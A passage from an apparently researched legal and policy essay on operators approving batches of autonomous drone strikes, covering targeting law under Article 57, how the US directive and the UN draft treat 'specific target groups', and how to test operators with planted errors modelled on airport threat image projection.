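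This argument removes a restriction on developers, but it also removes a defence. If the law doesn't require human judgement, a human pressing a button is no evidence of compliance. Article 57 would be satisfied by an exception-mode swarm that verified each target very well, but not by a consent-mode swarm with a poor classifier and an operator who never looked. The developer would have to prove that the system performs the whole analysis for each target, including whether a strike beside the occupied house is proportionate. Sari notes near-universal agreement that current AI can't make such judgements.

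Jensen also borrows an example from Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot attacks through bad weather and can't see the target. The pilot hasn't gathered any intelligence or done any legal analysis, and relies on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. Militaries accept this as normal, so a swarm operator might claim the same right to rely on others. The claim is fair if others have done the work. A targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed the pilot's target before takeoff, but a lorry that software labelled five minutes ago may not have been reviewed by anyone.

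At a workshop that SIPRI held with 27 legal experts in 2022, Bruun and colleagues found agreement that people may rely on autonomous functions for part of the work, but only within limits. Most participants thought that engineers could program a system to respond to doubt, but only as a safeguard in addition to human evaluation. The participants did not agree on where the limits lie. The United States and the United Kingdom hold that people can exercise their judgement well before a strike if the technology and circumstances allow, whereas others want it reasonably close in time to the attack. An approval at noon for strikes at six might be acceptable in the United Kingdom but not elsewhere, so a weapons reviewer has to know which view their own government takes.

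### When the interface causes the shortage of time

The duty to verify targets requires an attacker to do everything "feasible", which means everything practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. An operator with 60 seconds can't study twelve pictures. But the attacker built the interface, so it is hard to say whether the attacker can use that limit to argue that closer checks weren't feasible.

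The attacker can reasonably argue that the operator did what was feasible. The legal standard is based on the circumstances ruling at the time, and the operator had a minute. Bruun and colleagues include the weapon's technical characteristics among the factors that determine feasibility, and nobody can redesign a screen during an attack. During a longer window, launchers may fire or drive away, and Sari accepts that human checking can be so slow that the military advantage disappears.

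One argument against this is that the duty binds those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out, and a planner who chose on Tuesday to use a twelve-target batch on Thursday was not short of time. Bruun and colleagues' list of circumstances also includes whether other means are available to achieve the same advantage. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon can't itself justify omitting a precaution, even one that would have been feasible only with another weapon or method. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would do, the attacker may have to use the slower one.

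The enemy's movements limit how long the operator has to decide, but the attacker can shorten that time further. Suppose the launchers are likely to stay where they are for five minutes and the drones need two minutes to reach them. The operator could then have three minutes to decide. If the software allows only one, the attacker has given up the other two. With the same 15 seconds for reading the map and pressing the button, three minutes would leave nearly 14 seconds per target instead of just under four.

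Even when the enemy really leaves only one minute, the attacker may have other choices. Three operators could take four targets each, which gives every target about eleven seconds. One operator could release the four most urgent strikes and leave the rest. These options require more people or give up opportunities to strike, and sometimes a commander will have good reason to reject them. But the commander should have to give a reason other than the number of targets on the screen.

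The operator can therefore plead lack of time more convincingly than the commander. The operator did what was possible with the equipment provided, but the commander chose that equipment, batch size and countdown for this attack, perhaps with alternatives available. Article 57 is harder to apply to the officials who bought the interface three years earlier, since buying software is not planning an attack. The legal review of new weapons is the better place to catch their mistakes.

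Lack of time does not make a doubtful target lawful either. An attacker who has done everything feasible and still only suspects that target 7 is a launcher may not strike it. In exception mode, the strike goes ahead anyway if the operator runs out of time. This is hard to reconcile with any of the national standards on doubt, unless someone or something else has already verified the target.

### Cancelling after the release

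Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the strike would be unlawful. The drafters dealt with those who launch attacks separately from those who plan them, because a planner's earlier observations may prove wrong and circumstances may change.

The paragraph does not expressly require that a weapon be recallable. Jensen points out that armies have long lawfully fired artillery shells, which nobody can call back. On his account, attackers must keep applying the law until they launch. Yet he also holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors. These positions are consistent if a drone in flight is more like an aircraft on its way to a target than like a shell. The comparison to an aircraft seems fair for a drone that will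 circle for twenty minutes before it dives, but weaker for one ten seconds from impact.

According to Bruun and colleagues, a number of states take the duty to cancel to mean that a person must be involved in real time while the weapon applies force, while some others see no general obligation to stay in control after activation. The ICRC says that designers need to let the user monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. It says a weapon that doesn't allow this should have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose.

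None of these positions refers to a control that stops one strike out of twelve. Suppose the operator releases the batch, and three minutes later a patrol reports that target 7 belongs to a water company. Four drones have already struck, drone 7 is a minute away, and seven others are still flying. If the interface has only a button that stops everything, the operator can comply with Article 57(2)(b) by pressing it, and the article itself probably requires no more than that. Pressing it cancels strike 7, but also up to seven sound strikes.

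The operator is not allowed to let drone 7 continue on the grounds that the other seven strikes are valuable. A commander who equips the swarm with only a general stop, which cancels all eight strikes at once, has therefore accepted that one late report about one lorry may end the whole operation.

The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods provides a stronger argument for being able to stop each strike separately. The ICRC says this duty may, in some circumstances, require an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't. The same reasoning applies to two control modes on one swarm. If the software can stop drone 7 alone and the commander switches that function off to keep the screen simple, it will be difficult to argue that stopping one strike wasn't feasible. The argument for a separate stop is much weaker if no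 such function exists and the drones reach their targets in 20 seconds.

A stop control is also useless unless somebody learns of a reason to use it. The duty to cancel arises only when the problem "becomes apparent", so an attacker could avoid it by not looking. An operator who receives no pictures after the release will rarely notice a problem. The ICRC's demand for information during the attack, as far as feasible, addresses this. For a batch, someone must be assigned to watch for late reports and final pictures, and must be able to match each one to the right drone. This work will not get done if it is left to an operator who is already studying the next twelve targets.

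The drones can detect some problems themselves. A Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting, and a strike drone could likewise turn away if its target no longer matched the approved picture. That would protect a bus that had taken the launcher's parking place, but not target 7, which looks like a launcher throughout the drone's descent, so only the patrol's report could save it. The ICRC also maintains that technical features such as self-deactivation don't by themselves fulfil the attacker's duty to take precautions.

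Proportionality is also hard to assess when drones find their own targets, because nobody can weigh the harm to civilians near an object until a drone has found it. Sari describes three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which current systems can't do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. The last option is the easiest to build, but it would make the drones much less useful. In a farming valley, for example, the enemy would soon learn to protect launchers by parking them beside barns.

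## How weapons policy and draft treaty texts treat a group of targets

The duty to verify targets applies whatever weapon an attacker uses. Some policies add rules, such as extra reviews or limits on where a weapon may search, but only for weapons they define as autonomous. Both the main American policy and the latest United Nations text make an exception for some weapons whose users have chosen a group of targets. How an operator approves twelve strikes may therefore affect which rules govern the swarm.

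### "Specific target groups" in the American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons by who selects the target. As Sari quotes it, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

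Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. Both kinds must let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

The directive doesn't limit how many targets a specific group can contain or how far apart they can be. A tank platoon in one field is an easy case, but "the launchers in this valley" could mean two things. If the operator has seen four launchers and means those four, they are a group, and the drones only have to find them again. If the operator means any launcher the drones find there, the operator has selected a category and the drones will select the targets. One test is whether the order covers a fifth launcher that drives into the valley ten minutes later, since that launcher would belong to the category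 but not to the group.

It is also unclear when an operator has "selected" targets that software proposed. In consent mode, a developer can argue that the operator selects them by pressing the button, which is plausible if the operator looked at them first. In exception mode, an operator who stays silent has selected nothing. Unless someone selected the targets earlier, the swarm then resembles what the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which can strike without further input unless an operator stops it. Switching from consent to exception mode could therefore change the swarm's classification, so a reviewer should examine every mode the software offers.

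Sari's paper, which cites web pages consulted in August 2026, still uses the January 2023 version of the directive. The White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to update the directive, so a reviewer should check whether any newer version keeps the words "specific target groups".

### How the UN text gained an exception

The UN discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts has spent three years on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as states comment. The July 2024 version, as reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target by itself after activation.

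The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could also identify the target. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so the draft covered a swarm sent to hit any launcher in a valley. It had no exception for weapons whose users had chosen the targets themselves.

That exception came in 2026. A March draft excluded systems whose users determine the "specific target(s)", and the draft of 5 June changed this to the "specific target or group of targets". Under the March wording, someone who sent drones against four tanks would have had to determine each tank. Under the June wording, determining the group could be enough. The June draft also left unclear whether the group had to be specific, because "specific" appeared only before "target".

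At the group's last session, which began on 31 August, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". The unofficial automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that the phrase caused much disagreement.

### A specific group or specific targets

The ICRC suggested "group of specific targets" instead, and Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh supported it. Bangladesh argued that the chair's word order could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas the ICRC's made clear that a human had determined each one. In den Bosch replied that his word order was deliberate, because the word "group" adds nothing if every member is an individual target. Mexico proposed dropping "group of" and writing "specific target or targets".

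In den Bosch was right about the grammar, but his critics wanted the result he described. They disagreed about whether a person must know each target or only the formation it belongs to. Suppose a civilian fuel tanker has joined a convoy of eleven army lorries for safety. An operator can identify the convoy correctly without noticing the tanker, and under the chair's wording has still determined a specific group.

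In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Norway offered the most precise test. It understood the exception to cover either one highly individualised target, such as a vehicle with a known number plate, or one group whose members are together in space and time, such as a convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road. If the operator had chosen combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, Norway would consider the system autonomous, even though a person picked all three.

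On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch put on record his own understanding of what a specific group is. According to the United Nations transcript, it is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", for example a formation they identified. If people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to strike, the system still falls within the definition.

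### Old decisions and older weapons

Some delegations objected to the exception because a person may choose a target long before the weapon strikes it. Ireland called this a loophole because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed also requiring users to determine the moment and circumstances of the engagement. Under that condition, an operator who chose a convoy at noon could not rely on the exception merely because the drones were still following the same lorries when they entered a town at three o'clock.

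In den Bosch added "and the moment of engagement" to a revised draft, and other states objected. Israel argued that what matters is who determines the target, and that a human has already made the critical judgement before the moment of engagement. China pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. It feared that the condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances of a future strike, because the weather and the enemy may change them. It suggested that users should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack".

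Singapore's point is fair, but its wording requires much less of the user. An operator can take a village into account and still send the drones through it three hours later. A time limit would be easier to check. The understandings that in den Bosch recorded on 4 September cover what a group is, but not how old a decision about it may be.

Czechia worried instead that a broad definition would automatically cover defences that have only seconds to react, such as air and missile defence and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. This concern is reasonable, but a separate exception for defences against incoming weapons would address it more directly than an exception for chosen groups. Nobody chooses an incoming missile in advance, so a missile defence mostly works from a category of target. The exception for chosen groups therefore does more for an attacking swarm with a target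 list than for the weapons Czechia wanted to protect.

### The three kinds of batch under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the three kinds of batch described earlier and to a convoy, which shows most clearly how the definitions differ. The entries are inferences from the wording, not official rulings. They assume that the swarm operates in consent mode and counts as a single system.

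| What the operator approves | American directive | UN text, as its chair explained it | Norway's reading | Mexico's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve scattered targets that people examined one by one | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Twelve scattered targets that software proposed and people accepted on the strength of a sample | Depends on what "selected" means | Depends on what "determined" means | Autonomous | Depends on what "determined" means |
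| One convoy that the operator has seen | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, unless a person determined each vehicle |
| Any launcher in the valley | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

All four definitions treat a search for any launcher in the valley as autonomous. They differ over lists and convoys, and sometimes the targets that people examined more closely are the ones that bring a swarm under the rules. On Norway's reading, the rules cover a swarm sent against twelve targets whose files analysts spent two weeks on, but not one sent against a convoy approved at a glance. This makes more sense as a measure of what remains for the machine to do, because the drones must find twelve separate objects again in twelve different places.

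A developer could avoid that result by calling each drone a separate system with one specific target, but this would be hard to defend if the drones take over one another's targets. In the August draft, in den Bosch described an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components that "operate together", as the drones in such a swarm do.

The second row of the table matters most for batched approval, because it concerns people who confirm what a machine proposes. If confirming a target counts as determining it, a force could take a swarm outside the definition by adding a button, even if the operator presses it half a second after the list appears. In den Bosch's phrase "have themselves determined" counts against that reading, and so does his example of a formation that the personnel identified. But a government could reply that people determine a target whenever they have the authority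 to refuse it. A better test would be whether the person had enough evidence, enough time and a control to reject each target. Under that test, the single button in the invented case would not take the swarm outside the definition.

Many swarms will be able to attack either a list of targets or a category of them. In den Bosch said on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. But the exception depends on what people did before a particular attack. If capability decides, a swarm that can hunt for launchers is always an autonomous weapon, even when it strikes only five chosen warehouses. If the exception prevails, the same swarm could be an autonomous weapon in one attack and not in the next. That would work badly for design rules, because engineers can't build in a shutdown mechanism for some attacks and leave it out for others. The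 American directive avoids some of this difficulty because its test is whether a weapon has any mode designed to work autonomously.

### Limits on the number of strikes

The December 2025 rolling text asked states to ensure that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for instance by restricting its types of targets, how long and where it operates, and the "number of engagements" it can undertake autonomously. It did not propose a number. The ICRC also wants to limit how many strikes one operation can include.

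The text changed considerably before September. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch removed a paragraph on 3 September whose "shall" sounded too much like treaty language to some delegations. Austria later complained, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The limit on engagements is therefore worth checking against the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

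The British organisation Article 36 proposed different controls in a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes. The paper distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when", as an artillery shell does, and applying it to a "what", as a landmine does. For the second kind of weapon, it proposes legal duties to control the time, duration and location of use. It would ban weapons that target people, those that can change the conditions under which they apply force, and those whose conditions people cannot effectively understand. In the invented case, a warehouse at fixed coordinates is a "where and when" and any launcher in the valley is a "what", so a batch containing both would need these controls only for the launcher strikes.

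Moyes also mentions a precedent for counting, which is that existing law limits the number of submunitions in some sensor-fuzed weapons. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target, and meets several other conditions. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon has ten, so it is over the limit. States have therefore agreed on a numerical limit before, at least for a weapon that comes in one casing.

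A swarm has no casing, so a limit would have to specify what it applies to. A limit of one strike per drone would still allow a thousand drones to make a thousand strikes. A limit per approval would be stricter, but an operator could still approve four strikes at a time, three times in a minute. A useful rule would therefore combine a maximum number of strikes with a minimum time for each target, or limit the total number in an hour. It would also have to cover lists of approved targets, because the December wording concerned only engagements that a weapon undertakes autonomously. A swarm that the exception places outside the definition could therefore strike any number of approved targets.

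Some states want more than a numerical limit. Bangladesh said that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and should extend to the specific targets. Cameroon argued that human design and programming of a system do not establish meaningful control at the moment force is used. The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not require a separate human decision for every strike. Türkiye said before the adoption that it did not read the references to control as requiring constant, direct control at every phase. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. One approval for a large batch could satisfy either Türkiye or Russia, depending on the context.

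### The decision of November 2026

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September and recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the agreed elements in November. The group described them as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could become a treaty or remain voluntary.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations to produce a draft treaty protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly to urge negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted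 against. The CCW operates by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision despite a majority of that size.

The Review Conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding, and attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

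The wording on groups may change again. The group recommended the definition's elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and In den Bosch repeatedly called it a working definition. Delegations that lost the argument over "group of specific targets" in September can therefore reopen it before 2028.

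## Testing and recording a batched approval

A reviewer can already plant known errors in simulated batches and count how many the operators catch, whatever the negotiators agree by 2028. The laboratory researchers did not run this experiment.

### Planting errors in simulated batches

Testers build batches from realistic pictures and maps and put an error in some of the batches. Operators work through the batches on the real interface, with the real countdown, without knowing which ones contain an error.

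The errors should resemble the three in the invented case, because each tests a different kind of attention, and an operator could catch every error of one kind but miss those of another. To catch the mislabelled lorry, an operator has to look at the picture of the target. To catch the occupied house, they have to look at what surrounds the target, and to catch the danger to drone 11, they have to study how the strikes depend on one another.

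The test compares batched approval with separate approval. One group of operators answers for all twelve targets with a single button, and another gets the same screen and the same total time but answers for each target. Any difference in the catch rate then comes from giving a single answer. A third group could see the targets one at a time, which would show whether displaying them together helps.

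Testers should measure the effects of batch size and time separately. Going from four targets to twelve in the same 60 seconds cuts the time per target too, so they should also try twelve targets in three minutes. If the catch rate recovers, the operators were short of time, but if it stays low, the size of the batch is itself a problem.

Most of the test batches should contain no error, because people miss errors more often when errors are rare. If one batch in 20 contains an error, presenting 60 errors takes 1,200 batches, or 20 hours at a minute each. Twenty operators could do this in an hour each. Putting an error in every second batch would cut the total to two hours, but the operators would soon learn to expect errors.

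The sessions should also last as long as real ones. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. European rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

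An operator may also notice an error in one strike and approve the batch anyway, so as not to lose the eleven correct ones. After some randomly chosen batches, testers should ask the operator to mark any target they doubted. Operators who missed the error need more time, clearer pictures or a smaller batch. Those who saw it and still approved the batch need a way to remove a single strike.

### What airports have learned

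Airports test their security screeners in this way while they work. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

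The largest test of whether the scores predict real performance is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million fictitious threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictitious threats had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, so people's scores on planted errors can predict how well they catch real ones.

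They also overstate how well screeners perform. Screeners caught a larger share of the fictitious threats than of the real items, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real bombs. One likely reason is that some of the fictitious threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images. They judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as an object at an odd angle, or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for images of loose items in trays and 8 per cent for images of bags.

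If testers paste a lorry into a drone picture and its shadow points the wrong way, they will measure how well operators spot bad shadows. It would be better to use the swarm's own cameras to film real lorries carrying pipes.

Testers also have to keep replacing the errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years to around 90 per cent. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, an early study, recommended a large library of representative threat items.

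A baggage screener who misses a fictitious bomb does no harm, because the bag contains no bomb. In a live strike batch, a fictitious target would take up seconds the operator could spend checking real ones, and if the operator approved it, a software fault could send a drone to whatever was at that location. Planted errors therefore belong in simulators and exercises. The nearest equivalent of a covert test would be an exercise with unarmed drones in which staff park a civilian lorry among the target vehicles without telling the operator.

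Like the radiologists, airport screeners give a separate answer for each item. Their results therefore support using planted errors to measure attention, but they don't support approving twelve targets with a single button.

### How many planted errors are enough

Operators who catch all 60 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of about 5 per cent. If the miss rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a perfect score, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, roughly 3/*n*.

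| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One miss among the 60 raises the limit to about 8 per cent. Whether a 5 per cent miss rate is good enough depends on how many errors reach the operator. If 5 per cent of targets are wrong and the operator misses 5 per cent of those, about 3 per cent of twelve-target batches will contain a wrong strike.

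The rule fails if testers put several errors in one batch, because those errors are not independent. An operator who is distracted for a minute may miss all of them, and one who finds the first may search harder for the rest. If operators checked twelve batches with five errors each and always caught all five or none, the 60 errors would provide only as much information as twelve, and a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of 22 per cent. The main test should therefore have at most one error per batch.

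Errors shown to the same operator are not fully independent either, so testers should spread them over many people and look at individual results. An average miss rate of 5 per cent could mean that one operator in twenty misses every error and the rest miss none. But it takes many errors to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues found that screeners needed to see about 100 fictitious threats each before 70 per cent of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them, and nearly 190 once most screeners scored near the maximum. Sixty errors shared among 20 operators can help testers judge an interface, but they are too few to show who needs retraining.

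Each type of error also needs its own count, because the catch rate for 60 lorries does not show how often operators would catch an occupied house. Testing three types of error under two arrangements, with 60 errors for each combination, takes 360 errors. At one error in 20 batches, that is 120 hours of work, or six hours for each of 20 operators, which is feasible for a weapons programme. Comparing two arrangements takes slightly more errors, about 80 in each, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent.

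### Counting sound strikes that operators stop

An operator who rejects every batch stops every wrong strike but also every sound one, which might let a launcher survive and fire. An article in the trade magazine Airport (2002) makes the same point about screeners, who could find every threat by rejecting every bag but would cause long queues. Testers therefore have to report both the share of wrong strikes that operators stop and the share of sound strikes that they stop.

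When an operator can only approve or reject a whole batch, the design itself causes some sound strikes to be stopped. Suppose a test has 100 batches of twelve strikes, and five of the batches contain one error each. An operator with perfect judgement rejects those five batches and so stops 55 sound strikes. If the same operator could reject individual strikes, no sound strikes would be stopped. Testers should report these 55 separately from sound strikes that an operator stops by mistake, because better training would not reduce their number.

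They should also record why the operator stopped each strike. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's system stored only total counts of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of them for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

### A record for each target

After a real strike on target 7, the civilian lorry, an investigator needs to know what the operator could have seen and done. A log entry showing that the operator approved the batch at 14:02 helps little, because it would be the same whether the operator had studied all twelve pictures or none. Reconstructing the decision on one target requires a much more detailed record.

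| What the record holds | What it can show about target 7 |
|---|---|
| The picture, label, confidence score and map as they appeared on the screen | Whether the pipes were visible |
| Each file the operator opened, and for how long | Whether the operator could have seen them |
| The operator's identity, the control mode and the time allowed | Whether silence counted as approval |
| The exact version of the plan and of the software | Which drone, aim point and route the operator accepted |
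| Every strike that someone removed or held | Whether anyone had already objected to the lorry |
| Every change after the approval, and who or what made it | Whether the approval still covered the strike |
| Late messages and the last picture before impact | Whether anyone had reason to cancel |

The saved picture must be the one the operator saw, because a sharper original may show drainpipes that were a grey smudge on a small screen. The airport's covert tests are a modest model for this. Staff logged the type of item, where they had hidden it, the checkpoint, the machine, the time and the result. The quality control team then looked at the saved X-ray image and reassessed how hard the item had been to find. An investigator could use the saved picture of target 7 in the same way to judge whether a careful person would have noticed the pipes.

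Viewing times are better evidence that a file was not examined than that it was. If a file was open for 0.3 seconds, nobody studied it. If it was open for ten seconds, the operator may have examined the lorry, answered the radio or thought about target 9. Operators who know that supervisors check these times may also leave files open to appear thorough. Eye-tracking would show where the operator looked, but people can look straight at a picture without considering whether its label is right.

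Tests with planted errors can help investigators interpret the viewing times in a real log. If operators who see a file for three seconds catch no more errors than those who never open it, an investigator can treat a three-second viewing as no examination. The testers should set the viewing times themselves in some trials, because operators look longer at pictures they already doubt.

### The duty to review new weapons

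Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives states a legal reason to run such tests. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Some states that have not joined the Protocol review their weapons too, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*.

It is sensible to review the swarm and its approval screen together, because the screen helps to determine what the drones hit. A developer might argue that the screen is office software and not a weapon, but the article also covers means and methods of warfare.

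The article does not prescribe a procedure. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) lists practices that the ICRC identified in talks with governments, including starting early, involving several disciplines, and examining empirical evidence and the weapon's intended use. For a batched approval, the intended use includes a tired operator working against a countdown. The ICRC holds that reviewers must be satisfied that an autonomous weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use. A demonstration by the company's own engineers, with no time limit, can't establish that the weapon is lawful under those conditions.

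The ICRC also holds that a state must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects. An engineer may be able to raise the maximum batch from four targets to twelve, or switch from consent to exception mode, by editing one line in a settings file. Either change could allow more wrong strikes, so reviewers should treat both as modifications. A practical solution is to clear the swarm only for the batch sizes, time limits and modes that testers have tried.

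The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires tests of the operator as well as the machine. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether those users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent unintended results. The manual also requires a set of test data that the developers never see, which would be a good source of planted errors. However, it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it does not cover the part of an orchestrator that uses a language model to turn a commander's spoken order into a plan.

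Testers also lack settled measures of how people and autonomous systems work together. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the department's measures "not yet comprehensive or mature". The catch rate for planted errors would fill only part of this gap, but it measures whether the approver catches errors, which matters most in a batched approval. Requirements may also change often, since the White House now wants the directive on autonomous weapons reviewed every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

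### Findings that should change the design

Reviewers should set their limits before the test, or they will be tempted to accept whatever result it produces. They should reduce the batch or allow more time if:

- operators catch clearly more errors when they have longer for each target;
- time regularly runs out before operators have opened the files on targets that nobody else has examined;
- the catch rate falls during a session of normal length.

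They should reject the design if:

- operators notice planted errors but approve the batch to save the other strikes;
- the plausible miss rate for any serious type of error stays above the limit even in the smallest useful batch;
- operators meet the limit only by stopping so many sound strikes that commanders would press them to approve more;
- a target that the operator removed comes back, or the plan changes materially after approval without a new decision;
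- the record can't show what the operator saw of one particular target.
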